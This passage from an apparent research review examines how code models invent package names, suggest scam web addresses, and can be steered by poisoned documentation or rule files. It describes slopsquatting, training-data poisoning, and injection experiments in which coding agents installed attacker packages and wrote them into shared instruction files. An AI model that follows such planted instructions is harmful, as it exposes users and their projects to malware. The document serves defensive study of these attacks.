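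The rates resemble those of the best commercial models in 2024, and DeepSeek, the one open model, is no longer far behind. But Churilov took package names only from install commands and import lines, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models directly, so the similar rates are weak evidence that the problem hasn't improved. This difference in method might also help explain why Python's rates are now higher than JavaScript's, when they were lower in 2024.

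The November version replaces all the figures in earlier versions, which reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. In those versions, Churilov used package lists from 2025, so he counted packages registered after the lists were made as invented. He also counted the import names of real packages as invented package names. For Claude Haiku 4.5, invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and import names accounted for 189 of the 296 he removed. Churilov withdrew his explanation that Haiku did better than the larger Sonnet because it had used extended thinking, since his code had never switched that feature on for either model.

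### Names that all five models invented

Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. Earlier versions of the paper gave 127, although the stored data contained 139. Of the Python names he removed, 26 came only from correct import lines.

These 104 names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. Each model mentioned each of them about five times on average in 40,000 prompts, or roughly 130 times per million. The other names averaged fewer than two mentions each across all five models. An attacker would therefore gain far more by targeting these few shared names than by picking invented names at random. They could also find the shared names cheaply, as Churilov estimates that the API calls for his whole study cost about $1,160.

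Outsiders cannot register some of the shared names, because PyPI blocks certain names and npm lets organisations reserve a prefix that nobody else can use. After Churilov sent the earlier list to PyPI's security team, the team reported that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names. The security company Socket judged that 12 of the 18 JavaScript names were available. Churilov has not updated the PyPI figure for the corrected list.

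The shared names are compatible with the earlier finding that 81% of invented names came from only one model each. That figure counts each distinct name once, however often models mention it, so a few names that several models invent can still make up a large share of the mentions. Across pairs of Churilov's models, the names that both models invented averaged 22% of all the names that either invented.

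### Do scarcer topics produce more invented names?

Both studies split their prompts by date, which allows a rough test of scarcity. The "recent" Stack Overflow questions (LY in Churilov's data) were the most popular ones from 2023, and the "all-time" questions (AT) were the most popular from earlier years. The prompts based on package descriptions covered either packages that had become popular in 2023 or packages that were already popular. The table gives Churilov's rates for all five models combined, as a share of package mentions.

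| Prompts | All-time (AT) | Recent (LY) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow questions | 2.28% | 3.10% |
| Tasks based on package descriptions | 4.79% | 5.44% |

Every model had a higher rate on the recent prompts in both rows. Spracklen and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024, with rates about 10% higher for recent topics. Some of those topics were probably too new to appear in those models' training data. This can't easily explain the 2026 results, because the newer models have presumably trained on text from 2023. They may still have seen less text about these topics than about older ones, which would support the scarcity argument.

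However, the recent questions may also differ in difficulty, since questions that collected the most votes over many years are often basic, while one that became popular in a single year may be more specialised. Neither set is about rare libraries, since the Stack Overflow questions come from subjects with more than 5,000 questions each and the package descriptions come from the 5,000 most downloaded packages. The comparison mainly tests recency and gives only weak support to the idea that scarcity causes invented names.

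Programming languages with less public code offer another test. Djire and colleagues asked eight small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to recommend packages for tasks based on the 1,000 most popular packages in each of four languages. Pooling all the recommendations gives these rates of invented names:

| Language | All eight models | Without Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25% | 20% |
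| JavaScript | 28% | 23% |
| Ruby | 38% | 35% |
| Rust | 44% | 33% |

The second column, calculated from the paper's counts, leaves out one model that produced over half of the invented Rust names. Ruby and Rust still have clearly higher rates than the two more popular languages.

*Importing Phantoms* (2025) tested 11 models on Python, JavaScript and Rust. It measured the share of prompts that produced an invented package name, so its rates aren't comparable with shares of package mentions. It suggests that the shortage of Rust code in training data and the size of the package registry could explain why the rates differ between languages.

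Registry size can affect the measured rate of invented package names even if models behave the same way in every language. By late 2026, npm had about 4.2 million packages and PyPI about 857,000. A plausible guess is more likely to match a real package by chance in a larger registry, and the study then counts it as valid even if the package has nothing to do with the task. But size can't be the only factor, because npm was also much larger than PyPI in 2024, when JavaScript had the higher rate.

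Churilov's method could also make scarcity look more important than it is. To avoid counting correct import lines as mistakes, he used a list that matches about 1,157 common import names to their packages. If a rare library's import name differs from its install name and isn't on the list, a correct import still counts as an invented package. This mostly affects Python, where the two names often differ, and obscure libraries in particular.

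Models don't often choose obscure libraries unless asked to. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) tested six models on 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow. The median third-party library in the answers had about 7,000 GitHub stars and was almost eight years old. The study found no invented libraries, though it was small and used a temperature of 0.01. Spracklen and colleagues found that models naming a wider range of packages invented more of them. Models may therefore make most of their mistakes when they move beyond familiar packages.

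### Why models invent names

Spracklen and colleagues tested several simple explanations for the 76,489 distinct Python package names that the models invented. Only 133 matched a package that had been deleted from PyPI. Spelling mistakes explained few, as only 13% were within two characters of a real package name and almost half differed by six or more. About 9% were real JavaScript packages, so the models sometimes mixed up the languages.

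Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain invented package names either. When the team asked four models whether particular packages were valid, three of them were more than 75% accurate at recognising names they had invented.

#### Confusing import names with install names

If a library's install name is rare in a model's training data, the model may suggest installing the library under its import name. Latendresse and colleagues found 24 cases in which a model imported a well-known library, such as OpenCV, by a name that differs from its package name. Only five of the answers explained what to install, so the user had to guess the package name in the rest.

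Programs import the machine-learning library scikit-learn as "sklearn", but the PyPI package with that name is deprecated, so a registered name is not always the right one to install.

#### Blending naming conventions

Models also learn how package names usually look. Many JavaScript package names start with an organisation's name, so a model that knows this prefix and what a package should do can build a plausible name for a package the organisation never published. Python package names follow no single convention. They may be one word or several joined by hyphens, underscores or dots, and Churilov suggests this gives models more ways to build a wrong name.

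Models show the same habit clearly with packages for the Go language, because Go package names are usually web addresses. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) studied shell commands that install Go packages. Small models mostly produced addresses on sites that do host Go packages, but more than half of the GitHub addresses they wrote were invented.

This is probably the same kind of guessing that let StarCoder2-15B call some rare cloud APIs correctly. It works well when names follow a strict pattern and the prompt describes the function, but badly for packages, because their authors can choose almost any unused name.

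#### Shared training text

Different companies train on much of the same public text, so if tutorials and forum posts refer to a package by an informal name, several models may learn the same mistake. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, found a similar pattern in the versions of real libraries that models choose. Ten models favoured the same small group of old releases, which were 9 to 31 months behind each model's knowledge cutoff, and many of which had known security flaws. This suggests that shared text can lead different models to the same specific choices, and not only to the most popular libraries.

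Churilov considers both shared text and naming conventions plausible causes of the 104 common names, but he can't tell from his data which is responsible. Researchers could search an open dataset such as The Stack v3 for these names. If tutorials or source files contain them, the models probably copied the mistake; if not, the models more likely built the names from familiar patterns.

If ordinary errors in a few tutorials can teach several models the same false name, an attacker might do the same deliberately by publishing similar text. Chaudhari and colleagues already made a model import a made-up module by poisoning its instruction data. An attacker who planted a false name on public websites could choose one that is still unregistered, instead of searching for one that models already invent.

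A false package name can also come from the user's prompt. When Djire and colleagues put fabricated package names into the prompts, the share of invented names rose by up to 45 percentage points, and in Ruby it reached 81% to 95%. The prompts were deliberately hostile, but a programmer who half remembers a name might have a similar effect.

### An API with few examples and a name with none

An attacker who poisons training examples of a rare API has to wait for a developer to train a new model on them, and can then reach only the few people who use that library. An attacker can exploit an invented package name right away by registering it, because existing models already suggest it. People have registered a small number of these names, some without bad intentions.

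Scarcity also works differently for rare APIs and invented package names. No invented name has any clean examples, yet some appear in answers from all five of Churilov's models and others appear once. Scarcity therefore can't explain which names are useful to an attacker. That depends on how many people ask for the kind of task that produces the name and how consistently models give it.

The invented name most useful to an attacker may therefore be close to that of a popular library. Confusion between import and install names, for instance, can happen with some of the most widely used Python libraries, which have millions of users an attacker could reach. Models might be less reliable on an obscure topic, but they would also get fewer requests about it.

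If an obscure library's install name differs from its import name, a model could both misuse its API and invent a package name for it. To measure this, researchers could ask models for each package's install command and code that uses it, covering packages at every level of popularity, from the most downloaded to those with only a few users. They should inspect each package to see which modules it provides, so that they don't count correct imports as mistakes.

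## Package names and scam addresses found in real use

Confirming a slopsquatting attack requires evidence that models suggested the package name before anyone registered it, that the person who registered it meant harm, and that victims installed the package because a model suggested it. There were no confirmed cases when TechRadar covered Socket's April 2025 research in *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware*. Several cases since then look like attacks, but each lacks part of this evidence.

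### An empty package with 30,000 downloads

In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024), Lanyado of Lasso Security put about 48,000 programming questions to four models, then tested whether anyone would install a package that models had invented. One of the invented Python packages was huggingface-cli. Hugging Face has a command-line tool of that name, but programmers install it through the huggingface_hub package. Lanyado saw models suggest the name repeatedly and uploaded an empty package under it in December 2023, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024).

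The huggingface-cli package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Automatic scanners also download new packages, so Lanyado uploaded a second package with a nonsense name to see how many downloads came from scanners. He described the 30,000 as authentic. By February 2024, the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a research project at Alibaba, told users to install huggingface-cli.

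However, 30,000 downloads don't mean 30,000 people, because a server that reinstalls a project's packages before every test can download the same one many times a day. The downloads also don't show that a model was responsible, because somebody who knows the command huggingface-cli could assume the package has the same name without asking an AI.

In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen (2026), of the security company Aikido, examined npx, a tool that runs a JavaScript program by name and offers to download it from npm if it is missing. He searched the documentation and scripts of npm packages for npx commands that named unregistered packages, and registered 128 of the names himself. They were downloaded 121,539 times between July 2025 and January 2026, and three names accounted for 79% of the downloads. The most popular was openapi-generator-cli, whose real package has the same name with an organisation's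 prefix in front. Scanners and mirrors, which keep copies of the registry, usually account for only 60 to 100 downloads per release. Downloads also dipped over the Christmas holidays, which suggests that many came from people at work or from servers running their projects.

Eriksen does not blame AI for these names. He began the project after finding an instruction in one tool's official documentation to run a package that didn't exist. So huggingface-cli could have attracted many downloads even if no model had ever suggested it. An attacker who owned the name could have reached many machines, but Lanyado's experiment can't show how many of those installations began with a model's suggestion. Hugging Face is widely used, which fits the idea that the invented names most useful to attackers are related to popular software.

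### One invented name in 237 repositories

Eriksen also found a package name that a model almost certainly invented. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (2026) describes react-codeshift, a blend of jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real tools for rewriting code automatically. Eriksen traced the name to a single GitHub update from October 17, 2025, which added 47 "agent skills" written by a language model. Agent skills are instruction files for AI agents, and at least two of these included a command to run react-codeshift through npx. When Eriksen registered the name with a harmless placeholder on January 14, 2026, 237 repositories referred to it.

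Nearly all of the 237 repositories were copies. About 100 were forks that kept the file in its original place, one user had copied it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. The count therefore shows how far one mistake can spread, not how often models make it. Eriksen doesn't report testing whether models would invent the name again. A future model might learn the name from these files, although dataset builders discard many copies.

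The package had about 74 downloads on the day Eriksen registered it, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the following days. He attributes the 12 later downloads to AI agents following the skill files, because an unused package normally gets none after the first day. That is plausible, but npm's counts don't distinguish agents from people, and a slow scanner could explain some of the 12.

### The malicious unused-imports package

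The npm package unused-imports contained malware, according to *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (2025), a record in the public vulnerability database OSV. Installing it downloaded a second package from an outside server, and that package ran a program designed to steal access tokens for npm, Git and automated build systems. Koi Security (2025) listed unused-imports among 126 packages, with more than 86,000 downloads in total, in a campaign it named PhantomRaven. If each package had a single release, scanners and mirrors would account for only about 8,000 to 13,000 of these downloads by Eriksen's estimate.

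The real package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports, an add-on for a tool that checks JavaScript code. Koi Security argues that the attacker chose names that AI assistants would suggest, and that victims installed the packages on AI recommendations. But it gives no example of a model suggesting any of the names and doesn't explain how it knows why people installed them. Its list also includes names containing GitLab, Airbnb and Zoho, which look more like imitations of those companies' own packages.

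Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, identified another 88 packages from the same campaign, published between November 2025 and February 2026. They also use the word "slopsquatting", but they describe many of the names as chosen in the hope that developers would leave out an organisation's prefix. People can make that mistake without using a model, as the downloads of openapi-generator-cli showed.

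The attacker's intent is also in dispute. After Misal and Raj published their findings, the packages' author told them there had been no malicious intent. The author had supposedly collected the data to show affected organisations that they were vulnerable and to support claims for bug bounties, which are payments for reporting security flaws. Misal and Raj then softened their language and noted that the packages did not appear to have taken any passwords or tokens, which conflicts with the description in OSV. They had earlier given good reasons to doubt that the packages were research. The packages collected far more data than they needed to record an installation, nothing in them mentioned an experiment, and the author kept changing accounts. The code in unused-imports was almost identical to the later packages' code, so the author's explanation presumably covers it too.

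In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas reports that unused-imports still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, more than three months after OSV listed it. Durnas suggests that the downloads came from AI recommendations, other packages that depend on it or outdated instructions, and acknowledges that Aikido can't prove what the attackers intended. npm has since blocked the name.

### The npm campaign of August 2026

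In August 2026, somebody published hundreds of malicious packages on npm within about 48 hours. Many were disguised as components for mobile payments, and loading one in a program would download malware that could take control of the computer. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* tracked 788 packages. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counted 846 "components", and Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) counted 865 "artifacts" from 789 unique packages. The larger figures probably include several versions of some packages, which would put the number of distinct names close to 790.

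Despite its headline, OpenSourceMalware was unsure how the attackers had chosen the names. Its researcher Paul McCarty said that they "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names" (The Hacker News, 2026). Sonatype doesn't use the word "slopsquatting". It found that many names combined recurring terms, such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (short for "buy now, pay later"), with other words. The attackers seem to have automated the process, using many disposable accounts that each published a few packages.

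The evidence for calling this slopsquatting is weak. Neither OpenSourceMalware nor Sonatype reports asking a model for code and receiving one of these names. The attackers may have used a language model to generate plausible names, but that would not mean other models suggest the same names to programmers. An attacker who had studied models' mistakes would do better to register the handful of names that models repeat than hundreds of names built from the same few words. Typosquatting doesn't fit well either, because the names Sonatype describes are not misspellings of popular packages.

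Another possibility is dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under the name of a company's internal one and hopes that the company's software will download the public version by mistake. OpenSourceMalware suspects that the August campaign grew out of an earlier one called Moika, which published more than 250 packages in April and May. SafeDep (2026) found that some Moika packages impersonated a payment widget from Sberbank, a Russian bank, and others impersonated a Russian cryptocurrency company. In late May, Microsoft (2026) also reported malicious npm packages whose names mirrored companies' real internal packages. The August malware contained web addresses belonging to Russian financial companies, so the payment-related names may have been guesses at what such companies call their own packages, though this is also unproven.

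Researchers could easily test the slopsquatting explanation by giving models trained before August 2026 many programming tasks about payments and checking whether any of the roughly 790 names appear. Until somebody does this, it is safer to describe the campaign as a mass upload of malware under automatically generated names.

### How often people register invented names

These cases can't show how common such registrations are, because researchers have little reason to write about names that nobody registers. Churilov checked all 2,282 names that his five models had invented in April 2026 and found that people had registered 25 of them, or about 1%, by November 7.

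Churilov checked only the registry's information for most of these packages, not their contents. npm had removed one as malware, and another was an empty package that its publisher described as a name reservation. The malicious one is the closest to a complete slopsquatting attack, because a model is known to have invented the name before anyone registered it. But his data don't show why the attacker chose that name or whether anyone installed the package.

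He was able to test whether publishing a list of invented names attracts registrations because he accidentally made his own list public. He had sent the list of shared names to PyPI's security team and Socket on April 29, and it was online from April 30 to November 7. People registered one of the 104 published names (1.0%), as an empty package, and 24 of the 2,178 others (1.1%). In the main comparison, which he had planned before checking the registries, he matched published names with similar names that four of the five models had invented. People registered none of the 87 published names in this comparison and two of the 101 unpublished ones.

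The study was too small to detect a modest effect. Churilov calculates that it could reliably have detected only a rise in the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%. The actual result, no registrations among 87 names, is somewhat more informative because it would be unlikely if the true rate were 10%. But if publication had doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, there would still have been about a 17% chance of that result. Few people may have noticed the list, since Churilov knows of only 20 downloads of the archive that contained it and one public copy. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a list of invented names circulated widely among criminals.

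It is also unclear whether the 1% has anything to do with AI. Models tend to invent plausible names, and a developer might choose one for a new project by coincidence. Churilov compared invented names only with each other. A comparison with equally plausible names that no model had produced would show how many registrations to expect by chance.

At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, had hosted malware before Churilov ran his tests. The registries had already removed those packages. The attackers didn't necessarily choose the names by studying models, because a model may have learned a name from text written while the malicious package was available, or the attacker and the model may both have arrived at the same variation on a popular name. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 were one character away from the name of a registered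 package, so many of these shared inventions are the kind of name that a typosquatter would choose.

### The fake Solana API

Models also suggest web addresses, and a false one can do damage without anyone installing a package. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from November 2024 in which a man lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running code from ChatGPT. He wanted a script to buy a token on Pump.fun, a popular trading platform on the Solana blockchain. ChatGPT first wrote code for a different blockchain, Ethereum, and then a general Solana script that used a legitimate library. When he said the script had to buy from Pump.fun, ChatGPT wrote code that sent his wallet's private key, the secret that controls the money, to a scammer's address. He fixed errors in the script over several rounds with ChatGPT's help, and lost the money within 30 minutes of running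 the final version.

The scammers had published documentation for their fake API on GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium. Pump.fun had no official trading API, so no official documentation existed. Only other companies offered alternatives, and some of those were also scams. N in the counting model was therefore small, and a few convincing pages could have supplied much of what a model learned about this call. General Solana code gave little protection because it could not contain the address of an official service that didn't exist. The order of ChatGPT's answers fits this explanation, since the first two scripts were harmless and the scam address appeared only after the request became specific.

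Pump.fun was popular, and many people presumably wanted to write trading scripts for it. An attacker may therefore gain more from a popular product with a missing or poorly documented API than from an obscure library. A web address also makes good bait because it is short and a programmer can't tell whether it is official just by reading the code.

One conversation isn't enough to tell whether ChatGPT learned the address in training or found it by searching the web, so Chen and colleagues tested whether models produce scam addresses without searching.

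### An audit of scam addresses in generated code

The audit began with about 307,000 entries in two databases of known scam sites, of which 28,570 still had readable pages. Three language models read the text of these pages and wrote about 265,000 programming requests that might use a site's content. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote code for the requests. The team extracted every web address from the code and checked it with three services that detect malicious sites. A program counted as malicious if any service flagged an address in it.

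On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which models wrote the requests and the code. Ordinary programmers would probably see a much lower rate, because every request in the audit was based on the text of a scam site.

Chen and colleagues then selected 1,377 requests that had made all four models produce malicious code, and gave them to seven models released in 2025. The table shows the share of requests that produced a malicious address. The third column, calculated from the paper's counts, leaves out the 342 requests that already named a scam site, because a model could copy the name from the request.

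| Model | All 1,377 requests | 1,035 requests that named no scam site | Share blocked by content filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 13.8% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 35.7% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 48.8% | 0.9% |

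Copying from the request evidently doesn't explain the results, because the rates hardly change without those 342 requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate largely because its filters blocked so many requests. Of the programs it completed, 22% were malicious, close to GPT-5's 25%. Because the team chose requests on which four models had already failed, these figures are even less representative of normal use than the 4.24%. They show that newer models from several companies often repeat the same kind of mistake, but developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, which the audit did not cover.

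About half of the benchmark's requests involve cryptocurrency, and the rest cover other topics. But Chen and colleagues did not measure how much legitimate text existed about each topic, so their results can't show whether topics with fewer sources produced more scam addresses.

### Contamination without deliberate poisoning

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam content has contaminated training data on a large scale. This is probably right, but it doesn't follow that scammers were trying to poison AI models. They spread convincing documentation across well-known sites to fool people, and web crawlers collect it. In the Solana case, the false documentation was certainly deliberate, but those sites would have been just as useful for deceiving programmers who searched for an API themselves.

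Some of the addresses may not have come from training data. A model can invent a plausible address, just as it can invent a package name, and a scammer may happen to own it. Many of the malicious addresses were not in the databases that the team started from, and the maintainers of one database have added 62 newly discovered domains to their blocklist. Chen and colleagues infer that these sites had probably operated undetected for over a year, because the models' training data ended before August 2024. But scammers could have registered some of the domains later, after models had begun to suggest them. The detection services may also have flagged some harmless sites, since a warning from one of the three was enough.

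Searching an open training dataset for the addresses would help distinguish between these explanations, as it would for invented package names. But even if an address appeared in many near-identical tutorials, it would still be unclear whether the scammers were targeting models or people.

### Attacks that leave no record

Malicious packages can stay online for months before anyone reports them. When Misal and Raj published their findings in March 2026, 81 of the 88 newer PhantomRaven packages were still available on npm, some of them nearly four months after the campaign resumed. Records of known malware are therefore incomplete. They are also biased towards campaigns that publish many similar packages, which investigators can connect through shared code and servers. An attacker who registered one carefully chosen name would be harder to notice.

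Researchers can't easily tell who installs a package, because registries count downloads but don't report whether a person, an agent or a scanner made them. They could find out by having the package collect information from the installing computer, but PhantomRaven's packages did this too, and other researchers classified them as malware.

Insecure calls leave even less evidence. A malicious package has an owner, an upload date and code that investigators can examine, but either an attacker or a careless programmer could have written a file that uses ECB mode. If a code model suggests ECB for an obscure encryption library, the suggestion looks like an ordinary mistake. None of the cases above involved an insecure call planted in training data, but such an attack could succeed without anyone recognising it, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

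## Poisoned documentation supplied to coding assistants

In the Solana case, ChatGPT may have found the scam address through a web search. That kind of attack only requires the attacker to control a page that the assistant reads while it works.

### Why assistants fetch documentation

Models are often better at using an old version of a library than the current one. In *Context for Coding Agents* (2026), Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for code that called an OpenAI model, and it used OpenAI's older interface. The newer one had existed for a year, but the training data contained far more code for the older one. Ng also saw models get calls to popular databases wrong when he chose less common parameters.

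Fetched documentation helps with new and changed APIs as well as the rare ones that Jain and colleagues tested. In *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), the share of programs that ran was 57% higher when the prompt included documentation than when it included a short description of what had changed.

Supplying documentation to a coding assistant moves the weak point from the training data to the page. A model can compare a page about a popular library with what it learned in training, but for a little-known library the page may be its only source. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models with documentation for four less common Python libraries. The models could sometimes cope with small errors, such as a parameter that didn't exist, by relying on similar APIs they knew or on the rest of the page. Neither would help much if the whole page recommended an insecure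 option. Example code improved the models' answers more than descriptions or parameter lists did, so an attacker would probably put the insecure option in an example.

A very small amount of poison may be enough to make a coding assistant write vulnerable code. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), about 48% of the code from one model, CodeLlama, was vulnerable after a single poisoned example, though some of that code would presumably have been vulnerable anyway.

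### Poisoned manuals in a searchable collection

*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) tested whether poisoned manuals could make a model import an attacker's package instead of a popular library. Its document collections came from public code datasets for Python, Rust and JavaScript. For each programming question, a search tool put the ten most relevant documents into the model's prompt.

The simulated attacker could add documents but not change existing ones, and didn't know what users would ask. The team copied real documents about the target library, added a recommendation for the attacker's package, and altered the text to make the search tool rank the copies higher. They prepared the documents using 80% of the questions and tested the attack on the other 20%.

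The table shows how often the models' answers imported the attacker's package. The figures are averages calculated from the paper's results for 12 package names in Python, five in Rust and four in JavaScript.

| Model | Python | Rust | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | 17% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 41% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 32% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14% | 24% | 10% |
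| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 68% | 12% |

Ye and colleagues emphasise success rates above 50% for popular libraries such as Matplotlib, which draws charts. But only GPT-4o-mini exceeded 50% on Matplotlib, at 68%, while the other five models ranged from 3% to 27%. All six are now old.

The team suggests that JavaScript did worse because its programs can import packages in more ways. A simpler possible reason, based on the team's own figures, is that only about two of the ten documents in the prompt were poisoned in JavaScript, compared with four to nine in Python and Rust.

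#### Which names worked

Names that suggested a safer, more robust or newer version of a library usually succeeded in more than 20% of answers. Misspelled names succeeded less often, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the models' ability to correct typing mistakes. Five of the six models never used a misspelling of `requests`, although, judging by the percentages, this test had only eight questions.

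The team concludes that models prefer names that sound trustworthy, but of the five names it tried for replacements of Seaborn, another charting library, the most successful contained the word "malware". That name averaged 38% across the six models, against 17% to 30% for the others. The test apparently used only 15 questions, so the order could be due to chance, but a reassuring name clearly wasn't necessary. The recommendation in the document probably accounted for most of the effect.

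#### Dominant libraries

Ye and colleagues also asked two models 100 times each to complete a line importing a machine-learning package. DeepSeek-V3 imported scikit-learn every time, and GPT-4o did so 98 times. They ran this test at a temperature of 0, but higher temperatures added little variety.

Without outside documents, a new package has almost no chance of appearing in a model's answer to a common request. Poisoned documents partly overcame the tendency to use popular libraries, leading models to replace scikit-learn, NumPy and pandas, three of the best-known Python libraries. This tendency also makes popular libraries attractive targets. If models use scikit-learn for most machine-learning tasks, a poisoned document recommending a replacement is relevant to all of them.

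### The Context Hub demonstration

Ng and a colleague built Context Hub, an open tool that lets coding agents fetch API documentation. Anyone can propose a page, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. Ecosyste.ms' *Context Hub* page listed more than 10,000 GitHub stars as of March 20, 2026.

Mickey Shmueli tested what a poisoned page could do and published the results in LAP's *“Stack Overflow for AI Agents” Sounds Great* (2026). He discloses in the post that he develops LAP, a competing tool that builds its documentation from official API specifications.

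Shmueli wrote poisoned guides for Plaid Link, an API that connects apps to users' bank accounts, and Stripe Checkout, a better-known API for taking payments. Each guide directed the agent to install a package that did not exist on PyPI and make it a project standard in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that the agent Claude Code loads at the start of every session. He ran Context Hub's software on his own copy of the pages, so the poisoned guides never reached the public collection.

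He ran Claude Code with three Anthropic models, from the small Haiku to the large Opus, at four levels of reasoning effort. He ran each combination ten times, for a total of 240 runs. The table shows the share of runs with each outcome.

| Outcome | API | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added the package to the project's code and dependencies | Plaid | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| | Stripe | 100% | 35% | 0% |
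| Added the package to CLAUDE.md | Plaid | 88% | 58% | 0% |
| | Stripe | 90% | 58% | 38% |
| Warned the user about the package | Plaid | 0% | 48% | 75% |
| | Stripe | 0% | 48% | 23% |

Larger models resisted better, but Sonnet sometimes both warned about the package and added it to the project in the same session. Opus never added it to the code, but in 38% of the Stripe runs it listed the package in CLAUDE.md. Programmers usually share that file with the rest of the project, so other people's agents would later read the instruction too.

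The results don't show that the less familiar API was easier to attack. Sonnet added the package to the code more often for Plaid, but with 40 runs per API the difference could be due to chance. Opus was more suspicious of the Plaid guide and never put its package in CLAUDE.md. Shmueli suggests that Stripe's larger range of add-on packages made the invented one more plausible. He also notes that the two guides differed in structure, so this wasn't a controlled comparison.

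The test instructions made the attack easier by telling the agent to always consult Context Hub and to follow the setup steps in its documentation. The test also began with the poisoned page already in place. Shmueli argues that an attacker could get such a page accepted, because maintainers merged documentation within hours while proposed security fixes waited without review.

His counts of what the agents wrote are fairly trustworthy, since a script searched the files for the exact package name. His description of the project deserves more caution because he has a competing interest. He writes that Context Hub had no security policy file, which explains how to report a flaw, but Ecosyste.ms's copy from the first day of his audit lists one.

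Another documentation service, Context7, had a similar flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, anyone with a GitHub account could register a library there and attach instructions, which Context7 passed to agents unfiltered. Its operator fixed this in February 2026. An obscure library not yet listed there might have been especially exposed, because an attacker could have created its first entry.

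### Rule files and setup instructions

An attacker can also write the agent's instruction file directly. Programmers share these "rule files" online. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added instructions to such files to replace a popular Python library with an attacker's package. Across five libraries and five open models, the agents imported the package in 79% of the tasks for which they would normally have used the real library. Text tuned on one agent also worked on others, including Claude Code, where success ranged from 31% to 59%. Success fell to 19% on tasks that involved changing a whole project, probably because the rule file was then a smaller part of the agent's input.

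Ordinary setup instructions can have the same effect. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) altered the README or dependency list of projects, then asked agents to set the projects up. The agents nearly always caught obvious misspellings of package names but sometimes accepted plausible variants, such as a name without its usual hyphen. They almost never caught instructions to download packages from an untrusted server.

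The software running the agent mattered as much as the model. The same model caught an untrusted server in all 10 runs with one program but in only 9 of 30 with another. With a different kind of server address, the model did better with the second program.

### Fetched poison compared with trained-in poison

| | Poisoned training data | Poisoned documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 160 files in the CodeGen attacks and 250 documents in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues | One page, if the assistant fetches that page |
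| Delay | Until a developer trains and releases a new model | None |
| People affected | Anyone who uses the model on code that contains the trigger | Anyone whose assistant reads the page |
| Removal | More training, which may weaken the attack only slowly | Deleting the page, although copies in projects remain |
| Evidence | A suggestion that looks like an ordinary mistake | The page itself, and often a record that the assistant opened it |

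Poisoned documentation looks like the easier attack for an outsider, who can test it on current models before publishing anything. The effect of poisoned training files depends on filters and training choices that an outsider can't see. But poisoned documentation is also easier to discover, because a victim who notices a strange package can look through the session for the page that recommended it.

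If an agent copies an insecure call from a poisoned page and the programmer publishes the project, that code may also end up in the training data of later models. This would matter most for a rare library, since a few dozen such projects could outnumber the clean examples. None of the experiments tracked poisoned code into later training sets, but the invented package name that Eriksen traced shows how widely copies of an agent's instructions can spread.

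### What still depends on scarcity

Popularity protects much less against a poisoned page than the counting model predicts it does against poisoned training data. The attacks in *ImportSnare* and the rule-file study all replaced popular libraries, and Haiku followed the Stripe guide in every run. Jain and colleagues saw the same weakness without an attacker when incorrect pages misled GPT-4o about common cloud APIs.

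A library's popularity may still protect it a little. Wang and colleagues found that their attack and most of the others they tried succeeded less often on libraries with more downloads, with a median correlation of −0.69. But they tested only five libraries, too few to rule out chance, and all five are widely used. Popularity has a similar but small effect on general knowledge questions. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), when a document contradicted a fact, most models followed the document at least 95% of the time, however famous the fact was. Llama was the exception, following the document only 72% of the time for well-known facts. Ye and colleagues expect attacks to work better where a model has less training data, but they didn't test this.

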